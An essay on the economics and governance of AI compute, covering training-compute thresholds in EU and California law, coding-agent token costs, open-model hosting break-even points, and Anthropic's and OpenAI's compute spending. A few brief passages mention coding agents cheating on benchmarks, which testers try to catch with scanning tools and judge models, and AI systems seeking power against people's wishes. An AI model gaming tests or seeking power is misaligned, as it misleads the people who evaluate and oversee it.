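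Cottier could have found some of this evidence before he wrote the post. Patterson and colleagues had written in 2021 that most companies use more energy running a neural network than training it, and that Alibaba, Amazon, Google and NVIDIA had designed inference-only chips. The estimates he had distrusted also look more plausible in hindsight. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported 1:4 ratio of training to inference computing, which puts inference at 80% of the total.

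### Why Cottier still preferred to govern development

In the original post, Cottier advised people who work on AI governance to concentrate on who can develop large models, not on who can deploy them. One of his reasons was that development cost about five times as much as the largest deployment, so fewer organisations could afford it. After the correction he could no longer use that reason for the most successful models, and he replaced it with one about when the money is due. With its unstated steps filled in, the revised argument is:

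1. A developer has to pay for a whole training run before it has a finished model to use or sell.
2. A company that deploys a model can start with one server and add more as its income grows.
3. Training therefore keeps out more organisations than deployment does, even if deployment costs more in total.
4. Governments can watch or restrict a few organisations more easily than many.
5. Governance should therefore concentrate on development.

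Frontier developers do face a large up-front cost. OpenAI needed a cluster worth about $800 million to train GPT-4 before it could sell access to the model. Cottier calls this "all-or-nothing", which is a little too strong, because a developer can rent its chips and raise money in stages, and a half-trained model is weaker but not useless.

The cost barrier also falls quickly for anyone who only wants to match an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this decline the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through computing power. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of 15 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a $13 million project would cost less than $1 million a year later. Governments that rely on high training costs can therefore slow the spread of a new ability, but probably only for a short time.

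Deployment can start small. Renting a server to run BLOOM would cost about $22,000, and Cottier noted that a company can use the income from a small deployment to pay for a larger one. If the biggest deployments need more chips than training does, they also need large data centres, which governments can find. Small deployments are harder to find, and they matter most if one person with one server can do serious harm.

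Cottier had other reasons that do not depend on cost. The developer has a new model first and can decide to keep its weights private. Once the weights are public, nobody can reliably take them back, so the developer's decision to release them may be the last point at which anyone has control. He also thought that much of the most extreme risk comes from AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, and that limiting who can deploy models would do less to prevent this than to prevent deliberate misuse.

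The correction weakens one of these supporting reasons. Cottier had written that developers are well placed to deploy their own models because training takes more chips than running them. This still holds for a small launch, but not for a service so popular that running it takes more computing than training did.

### Laws that count training compute

Several governments have written rules that depend on how much computing a developer used for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European and US federal thresholds and the UK's emerging approach, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. The costs in the table assume about one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4.

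| Rule | Threshold | Rough cost of a run at the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | $10 million | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $100 million | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | $100 million | Never became law |

Under the EU law, regulators presume that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. Under California's SB 53, according to the California Assembly, a developer that passes only the computing threshold must publish a basic report on each model. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have since passed laws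 on the same subjects (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Like Cottier, these laws treat training as a good point at which to identify the organisations that matter. SB 53 applies to a developer once it starts training a large enough model, according to the National Law Review. But its duties extend beyond training. The developer's report is due by the time it releases the model, and the California Legislature also included assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and does not limit who may train a model, so it is much milder than restricting development.

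Legislators might prefer to count only operations because estimates of the cost of one training run can differ by a factor of two or more. The final version of SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A run just above 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $100 million, so whether the bill applied to it could have depended on the price assumed for a chip-hour.

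Counting operations is more precise but not always easy. When the California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Outsiders will struggle to check while developers publish so little about their training runs. Epoch AI puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP, so an estimate off by a factor of three could put a model on either side of California's threshold.

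A fixed threshold also becomes less suitable over time. Chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross it. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that costs $10 million now will cost about $1.4 million in five years. Better methods also let developers build the same abilities with less computing, so a capable model can stay below the threshold.

The second problem has already appeared. Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's combined index but took only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By these estimates, Grok 4 is above both the European and Californian thresholds and Kimi K2.5 is below both.

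In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller companies, while richer ones could easily absorb the cost, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for recent frontier runs. His objection is partly valid for start-ups that can raise $10 million for a training run, but most firms that adapt existing models spend far less.

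### Ability that developers and users add later

Cottier's argument works best if a model's abilities are mostly fixed when its main training ends. But fine-tuning can add to them with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the amount at typically less than 1% of the compute for pre-training. The reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at mathematics took slightly more, but still under 4% as many chip-hours as training the base model.

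Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's law counts the operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes toward its 10²⁶ threshold. But adding 1% or 4% to the total will rarely push a model over the threshold, even if the change in ability is large, so counting the extra operations is a poor way to detect dangerous fine-tuning.

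Users can also get more from a finished model by using more compute at inference, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it answer many times and combining or choosing among the results. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, by repeatedly combining its own answers. Ansari suggests that an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does enough extra work at inference. These figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be below every threshold in the table.

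There are limits to how far extra inference can replace training. It did little for earlier models and became much more useful after developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so some of the benefit still comes from development. The user also pays for the extra computing with every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once. This makes inference an expensive substitute for training in a product with millions of users, but an affordable one for somebody who needs only a few very good answers, as a person planning an attack might.

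Governing inference directly also has weaknesses. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that ran the model itself, and fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. Cloud companies can check the identity of a customer who rents thousands of chips for months more easily than they can judge millions of small requests. Monitoring those requests also intrudes on users' privacy. A company's controls do not apply to people who run open weights on their own machines.

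Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but are not sufficient on their own. This seems a fair limit on Cottier's argument. The few organisations working at the frontier are still easiest to find during training, and a rule that applies at that stage can cover open models before their release. Such a rule is much less useful for judging what a particular model can do once people have adapted it.

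California may be moving towards covering both stages. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a statement from the governor's office, recommends independent safety tests throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes letting the state order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. None of these recommendations is law yet.

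## The cost of orchestrating existing models

A company that builds on someone else's model has no training bill, but it pays for every step the model takes on a customer's task. A coding agent, for example, is a program in which a model uses tools until a job is done. Suppose a customer asks one to fix a bug. The program sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as opening a file. The program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. After dozens of calls, the model has changed the code and run the tests. If the tests fail, the model tries again or someone discards the work.

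*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents attempting 500 bug fixes with eight models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 30% of the calls went to reading code and finding the cause, 34% to editing, 17% to testing, and the rest to setting up and finishing.

### The cost of a task that succeeds

Adding up the calls gives the cost of one attempt. Some attempts fail, so the price of a useful result is higher:

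cost per successful task = (sum over calls of [input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price] + tools + human review) ÷ success rate

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Cost-of-Pass*, though they count human labour as an alternative to the model, not as a review cost. If an attempt costs $2 and works half the time, a success takes two attempts on average and costs $4. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can tell a good result from a bad one. The cost per attempt must be an average that includes failed attempts, because failures tend to be expensive. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used about 2 million more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved.

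*Claude Code vs. Kimi Code CLI*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives average token counts for 322 programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its second-highest effort setting, used 9.75 million tokens per task over 95 calls. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used 8.89 million over 185 calls.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input, which is input the provider has recently processed and stored. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input, also per million tokens.

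| Type of token | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cost | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 8.95 million | $1.8 | 8.48 million | $1.7 |
| New input | 0.57 million | $4.6 | 0.35 million | $0.7 |
| Output | 0.23 million | $9.1 | 0.05 million | $0.5 |
| Total | 9.75 million | $15.5 | 8.89 million | $2.9 |

Artificial Analysis publishes the total tokens, the total cost and the share of input that came from the cache. The token split in the table is calculated from these figures, so it is approximate. Kimi's output count is especially uncertain because a change of one percentage point in its cache share would change the count by about 30%.

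Fable scored 58 out of 100 on these tasks and Kimi 49. If those scores are treated as success rates, a success costs about $27 with Fable and $6 with Kimi. Much of that gap comes from the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons and checks its work.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 56 | $44.22 | $79 |
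| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 58 | $15.47 | $27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 58 | $7.51 | $13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | $2.89 | $5.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, maximum | 49 | $2.94 | $6.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum | 39 | $0.58 | $1.50 |

At medium effort, Fable costs slightly less per success than Kimi. Its tokens cost four times as much, but it uses only 1.9 million of them. Cost also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna cost $0.18 per task in Anthropic's coding program, where it scored 22, and $0.34 in Moonshot's, where it scored 20.

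Counting the cost of human review can make Fable cheaper than Kimi per accepted change. One of the three tests behind the score, FrontierCode, checks whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Fable at extra-high effort scored 49 on it and Kimi 22. If a developer who costs $80 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt, review adds $20 per attempt, and an accepted change costs about $72 with Fable and $104 with Kimi. Fable is cheaper when a review costs more than about $7. These figures are rough because the token costs are averages over all three tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, FrontierCode also gives passing attempts between 70% and 100% of the marks, so the true success rates are somewhat higher than the scores.

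### Caching, routing and long contexts

Agents use so much input because the model has no memory between calls. Each call includes the whole conversation so far. If every call adds *k* tokens, the total input over *n* calls is

*k* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2.

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens in each of 100 calls sends about 10 million tokens in total, close to Fable's average. With 200 calls, it would send about 40 million. Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the input.

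Without caching, the average task in the example would cost about $85 with Fable instead of $15, and about $18 with Kimi instead of $3. But the discount doesn't last long. Moonshot charges the normal input price to keep text in its cache for five minutes and twice that price for an hour. If an agent waits all afternoon for a person's approval, the provider may charge full price for its history when it resumes. For a history of 200,000 tokens, that is $1.60 with Fable instead of $0.04.

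Another way to save money is to send easy calls to a cheaper model. OpenAI charges $10 for input and $50 for output with GPT-6 Astra, and a fifth as much with GPT-6 Sol. A company could try Sol first and call Astra only when Sol fails. If Sol handles 60% of the tasks and uses as many tokens as Astra would, the bill falls by 40%:

0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 of the cost of using Astra for everything.

This works only if the company has a cheap and reliable way to detect Sol's failures. Switching in the middle of a long task can also raise costs, because the new model has nothing in its cache. Reading a history of 100,000 tokens for the first time with Sol costs $0.20, while reading it from Astra's cache costs $0.10. Sol has to handle several calls, or write a fair amount of text, before the switch saves money.

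Differences between tasks can be much larger than a factor of five. Erol and colleagues found that a correct answer to a two-digit addition cost $0.00005 with a small Llama model and $0.019 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about 400 times as much. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, the small Llama was more expensive, at $15.33 per problem compared with $2.03 for the reasoning model o3-mini. Both of these figures assume that a human expert would step in wherever that was cheaper.

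They also tested two popular ways of using extra calls to improve answers: asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, and having the model revise its own work. In most cases, neither raised accuracy enough to justify its cost. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result may not hold for software tasks in which an automatic test can identify the correct attempt.

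Some providers charge more per token for very long inputs. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists long-context prices of $20 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so a new prompt of 800,000 tokens costs $16 before any output. Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices don't change with length up to a million tokens, and the same prompt costs $1.60. Customers who can wait for results can submit work to Kimi in batches and pay 40% less.

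### Falling prices for a fixed level of ability

In 2025, Cottier and his colleagues at Epoch AI measured how quickly these prices fall by tracking the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on a standard test. The price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12.

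The fastest declines came from the last year of the data, which ended in early 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue. A price per token also misses part of the cost, since a newer model may need more tokens to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* instead measures the cost of running the whole test. Using prices from April 2024 onwards, it finds that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best value. On the science questions, the factor was 31 for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

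The range of 5 to 10 is a better planning figure for a business, because customers pay for all the tokens. It is still uncertain for work done by agents, because the study's only data on fixing real software came from 19 models, too few to exclude the possibility that there was no decline.

### Why bills can rise anyway

Customers seldom keep buying the same level of ability. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a test on newly released models stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Within a few months, Claude Fable became cheaper at a given level of ability but more expensive at its maximum setting. Fable 5.2 at medium effort slightly outscored Fable 5.1 at maximum effort on the programming tasks, and cost $2.89 per task instead of $11.70. At maximum effort, the cost per task rose from $11.70 to $44.22, although Anthropic had cut its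 input and output prices by 20%. The new model used 24 million tokens, up from 6.7 million.

The previous upgrade, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, also raised the cost per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran both models on its general test of ability and found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task, because it wrote 1.7 times as much. The cost rose even though Anthropic cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which saved about $1.40 per task.

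On a test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 120,000 output tokens per task for Moonshot's Kimi K3, up from 42,000 for Kimi K2.6. It also reports that the price of output rose from $4 to $15 per million tokens. Together, these increases raised the cost of output from $0.17 to $1.80 per task. On the firm's general test, though, K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6, so the increase in tokens depends on the kind of work.

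Newer models don't always use more tokens. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list prices for input and output, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found them equally good at programming. Astra cost about 60% as much per task as Fable because it used fewer tokens than any other agent the firm had tested.

The move from chatbots to agents has raised token use far more than any change of model. Bai and colleagues found that fixing a bug with an agent took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question about what a piece of code does. (Their abstract gives both as 1,000.) Most of the additional tokens were input. In their runs, cached input was the largest part of the cost, even at its discounted price.

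Spending more did not reliably improve results. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every problem. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files.

This makes it hard to quote a customer a price in advance. Human programmers' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted token use. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to predict their own use, the predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model guessed too low. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the job, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) had more success with a cheap trial measurement,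 and found that describing the task more carefully can substantially reduce the tokens an agent uses on some jobs.

All of these measurements are for agents working alone. In a team, a lead agent divides a job among other agents, each with its own conversation, and then reads their reports. Splitting the work can reduce input tokens because each agent carries a shorter history, but the agents may read the same material, and their reports add to the lead's input. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents. An average programming task at low effort costs $2.49, so a request that used a thousand agents would cost about $2,500 if each agent used as many tokens as one such task.

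### Hosting an open model instead of calling an API

Because the rent on a server is fixed, hosting an open model becomes cheaper than calling an API when

tasks per day > daily cost of the servers ÷ API cost per task.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful test because both options exist. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. On 14 November, LLM Reference's *Best Open Source LLMs (2026)* (2026) ranked the model first for companies that run their own models.

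Kimi K3, the model before it, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If K3.1 Pro is the same size and each parameter takes half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 18 chips, or three servers of eight. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate used for Olmo 3, those servers cost

24 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $1,152 a day.

The average programming task costs $2.94 through the API, so hosting breaks even at about 390 tasks a day. Adding one engineer at $330,000 a year, the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for AI staff, raises the break-even point to about 700. Both figures assume the minimum hardware, with no spare server in case one fails.

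Whether the company can reach that volume depends on utilisation. If 390 tasks of 42 minutes each were spread evenly over the day, about 11 would run at once. If staff used the agent only during a 40-hour working week, nearly 50 would have to run at once to complete the same number of tasks each week. The company might then need more servers, which would raise the break-even point again.

A cheaper API makes hosting harder to justify. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open model, costs about $0.58 per task through an API. If it fits on one server of eight chips, at $384 a day, the company would need to run about 660 tasks a day for hosting to break even, more than with the much larger Kimi. Any cloud company can offer an open model, and *The Price of Progress* argues that this competition should keep API prices close to the cost of the chips. A firm hosting a model for one product then competes with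 specialists that keep their chips busy by serving many customers.

Cottier's BLOOM comparison favoured hosting for heavy users, partly because OpenAI's prices were so much higher than the cost of a server. The case for hosting now depends more on control, since a company may want to fine-tune the model or keep confidential documents on its own machines. By default, Anthropic requires customers of its Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

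### Engineering, testing and dependence on suppliers

Someone has to write the software that connects the model to a customer's files and databases and stops the agent when it goes wrong. Some tools also cost extra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions a fee per call for tools such as web search. A product for lawyers or doctors may also need licences for the case reports or journals that its model searches.

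Testing costs more than it appears to. Artificial Analysis runs each of its 322 programming tasks three times, or 966 attempts per model. Excluding grading, this costs roughly $15,000 for Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort and $43,000 at maximum effort. On one of the three tests, a second model grades the answers against 1,306 criteria and votes five times on each, for a total of almost 20,000 votes over three attempts. The firm also revised its tests seven times between May and November 2026 to add harder tasks and catch agents that cheated. A company testing its own product needs fewer tasks, but it has to repeat the tests whenever it changes models.

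Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a lot around other developers' models. In Artificial Analysis' comparison, Devin ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the Chinese GLM-5.3-Flash on Cognition's own hosting. Cognition also created FrontierCode, which has 132 unpublished tasks, a program that scans an agent's actions for signs of cheating, and a model that judges the doubtful cases. Customers don't pay for any of these by the token, so Cognition has to recover their cost through its product prices.

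Such companies also depend on their suppliers' decisions. Moonshot closed its K2 models to new users in October 2026 and plans to retire them by the end of December. A customer who moves from K2.6 to K3.1 Pro will pay $10 per million output tokens instead of $4. Because the K2 weights are public, that customer could look for another host, which users of a closed model can't do. Anthropic once suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and apologised to customers. It also sends many questions about biology and computer security to less capable models, which could be a serious problem for a company whose product deals with either subject.

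Price changes can help a company too. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company that sells subscriptions gains when prices fall and loses when they rise, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* points out that subscriptions are common for coding agents. Seven average programming tasks on Kimi K3.1 Pro, or three on Fable 5.2 at high effort, would use up a customer's $20 monthly fee. The company has to limit use, charge heavy users more or rely on most customers using very little.

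### From a first product to a frontier training run

A small team can build a first working product for roughly $300,000. Three engineers at $330,000 a year each would cost about $250,000 for three months. Five rounds of testing on the scale of Artificial Analysis's, using Fable 5.2 at high effort, would cost about $36,000, and a trial of 2,000 customer tasks another $15,000.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, about 1,600 times as much as the product. A more typical recent frontier run, at about $100 million, would cost around 330 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on team size. With the 20-person team that Cottier assumed for his coding assistant, staff alone would cost $1.65 million, about 1/300 of the cost of Grok 4's run.

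Salaries make up most of the product's budget, while the training estimates exclude salaries and experiments. For computing alone, the product's budget is $51,000 and the estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million, a ratio of nearly 1 to 10,000.

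## When the cost of running a model exceeds the cost of training it

A popular enough model eventually costs more to run than it did to train, because its developer pays for training once but pays for computing time with every use. Comparing the number of operations needed for training and inference gives a simple estimate of when this happens.

### The break-even point

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each training token, and inference takes about 2 for each token the model reads or writes. If a model has N active parameters, trains on D tokens and later serves T tokens to users, inference has used as much compute as the final training run when

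2 × N × T = 6 × N × D, which gives T = 3 × D.

A model's size does not affect how much it must be used before running it costs more than training it, because a larger model takes more compute for both, by the same factor.

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion, the break-even point is

3 × 15 trillion = 45 trillion tokens.

According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. Even at that size, it would take about 214,000 jobs to reach 45 trillion tokens.

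Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of its total traffic. Sacra reports that 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. If that share held in the third quarter, these customers paid about $13.4 billion. The average programming task on Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $19 per million tokens the model newly reads or writes, so that sum would buy about 700 trillion such tokens, or 7.5 trillion a day. A single model handling all of this would pass 45 trillion in six days, and one handling a tenth of it would take two months. The true volume was probably higher, because Anthropic's smaller models cost less per token and the estimate leaves out subscribers.

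GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion tokens, so its break-even point was 900 billion tokens of inference. The coding assistant in Cottier's 2022 comparison, with a million users, would have reached that point in about 200 days. Cottier still found deployment much cheaper than development, because he counted development as five times the cost of the final training run.

### What moves the break-even point

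Equal numbers of operations do not mean equal costs, because utilisation is usually lower in inference than in training. Measured in chip-hours on the same hardware, the break-even point is

T = 3 × D × (inference utilisation ÷ training utilisation).

If utilisation is 10% in inference and 40% in training, the number of tokens at which running a model costs as much as training it falls from 45 trillion to about 11 trillion. Training's advantage in utilisation may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

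Total token counts can overstate how much computing a provider has done, because cached input needs little new computation. About 92% of the tokens in the average Fable task are cached input. A provider with only that kind of traffic would have to handle about 550 trillion tokens to newly process 45 trillion.

Reasoning doesn't change how many tokens a model must write before running it has cost as much as training it, but longer answers mean the model reaches that number sooner. Suppose a billion people each ask a model one question a day. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the model writes 45 trillion tokens in 90 days. If each is 10,000 tokens long, the average during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the model writes that many in four and a half days.

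Reinforcement learning adds to the training side. It takes about ten operations per parameter for each token the model generates, so if the model generates R tokens, the break-even point becomes

T = 3 × D + 5 × R.

If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as it reportedly did for xAI's Grok 4, the break-even point doubles to 90 trillion tokens. Much of reinforcement learning is itself inference, but it counts as a development cost because customers don't receive the outputs. The coding agents that researchers use are also a development cost. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month. Counting all the inference a company runs would therefore overstate what it spends on serving customers.

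A model that is replaced quickly has less time to reach the break-even point. GPT-4.5 had been out for a little over five months when OpenAI released GPT-5. To serve 45 trillion tokens in that time, a model has to handle about 280 billion a day. But developers don't always pre-train a new model for each release. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the tokens that either model serves count towards the same pre-training run.

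The largest change comes from including experiments. The table applies each change separately to a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Assumption | Break-even point (tokens served) |
|---|---|
| Operations in the final run only | 45 trillion |
| Chip-hours, with 10% utilisation in inference and 40% in training | 11 trillion |
| As much reinforcement learning as pre-training | 90 trillion |
| Development takes 2.2 times the compute of the final run, as assumed for GPT-4 | 99 trillion |
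| Development takes 5.6 times the compute of the final run, as for Olmo 3 | 252 trillion |

Whether a company spends more on running its models than on training them can depend on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs, but only about a third of what it spent on all research and development computing.

### Anthropic's accounts

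On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes, the company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times the $1.2 billion it reported for the same period a year earlier. Its spending on compute and infrastructure grew nearly fourfold, from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion.

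Anthropic defines "compute efficiency" as its revenue divided by its compute costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains the measure and gives the ratio for late 2025. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the prospectus, gives the figures for early 2025. Sacra provides the 2026 figures and covers the update Anthropic filed on 2 November.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
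|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | About $3.0 billion | About $0.70 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic needed more chips at short notice. According to the updated prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this short-term capacity "costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. It accounted for about half of the quarter's compute bill. The short-term capacity and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

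Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes it largely to computing costs. But Sacra shows that $21.9 billion of it came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing, so the operating result is a better guide to the cost of building and running models.

The compute figures include costs other than those of serving customers, so the ratio does not give Anthropic's gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. The inference estimate depends on a reported gross margin of 40% and on revenue projected near the end of the year. The $6.8 billion total is close to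 the roughly $7.4 billion implied by the prospectus figures, but that does not show whether the split is accurate.

If the split was the same in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.4 billion on R&D computing and $3.5 billion on inference. Inference's share may well have been higher, since sales grew so quickly. The accounts show that all computing, including research, took 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third, so serving customers took no more than those shares. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took about 60% of revenue in 2025.

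### OpenAI's $50 billion for computing

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is roughly three times its 2025 spending, which was therefore about $17 billion. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. R&D had taken the larger share in 2024. An even split in 2026 would mean about $25 billion for each, and inference will cost more than that if its share has continued to grow.

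Leaked accounts fit the 2025 total but raise some doubt about the even split. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that almost $17 billion, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs that year, went to Microsoft. Zitron had found that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft counted as R&D, which leaves about $6 billion for everything else. On those figures, R&D still took the larger share of the Microsoft payments. But OpenAI also rents chips from other companies, and the Microsoft payments do not show how it used those chips.

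At Meta and Google, inference had exceeded training years earlier, though most of that inference was for services other than chatbots. OpenAI's inference roughly equaled its R&D computing by 2025, and had matched its final training runs well before that.

### How token prices pay for training

The price an orchestrating firm pays for tokens is the model developer's revenue. Part of it pays for the chips that produced the answer, and the developer has to recover the cost of training from what is left:

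revenue needed = development cost ÷ gross margin.

At a gross margin of 40%, a developer needs $250 million of revenue to recover the cost of a $100 million training run. If experiments bring the computing cost of development to $560 million, the developer needs $1.4 billion. The average programming task on Fable 5.2 at extra-high effort costs the customer $15.47, which would leave about $6.20 after serving costs. Anthropic would have to sell 16 million such tasks to recover the $100 million for the final run, or 90 million to recover the full $560 million.

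Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $184 million a day, so it would take in $1.4 billion in about eight days. That revenue also has to pay for staff, unsuccessful research and the next model, so the company could still make an operating loss.

The more tokens a model processes, the less each one adds to the price needed to recover the development cost. A development cost of $560 million works out to $12 per million tokens if spread over 45 trillion tokens, but $0.80 if spread over 700 trillion. A developer with few customers can therefore struggle to recover its costs at the market price, even if it trained a good model cheaply.

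Competition also limits what a developer can charge, because companies that host open-weight models have no training costs to recover. Sacra gives the example of Fireworks, an American company that hosts the Chinese model Kimi K3. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5.

Orchestrating firms can also switch model providers. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one could substantially reduce its revenue.

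Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks the company can cope with falling prices if usage grows faster than the price of a token declines. Revenue would then rise, but the extra usage also needs more chips, so the company is better off only if its cost per token falls as well.

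### Earning back the cost before the next model

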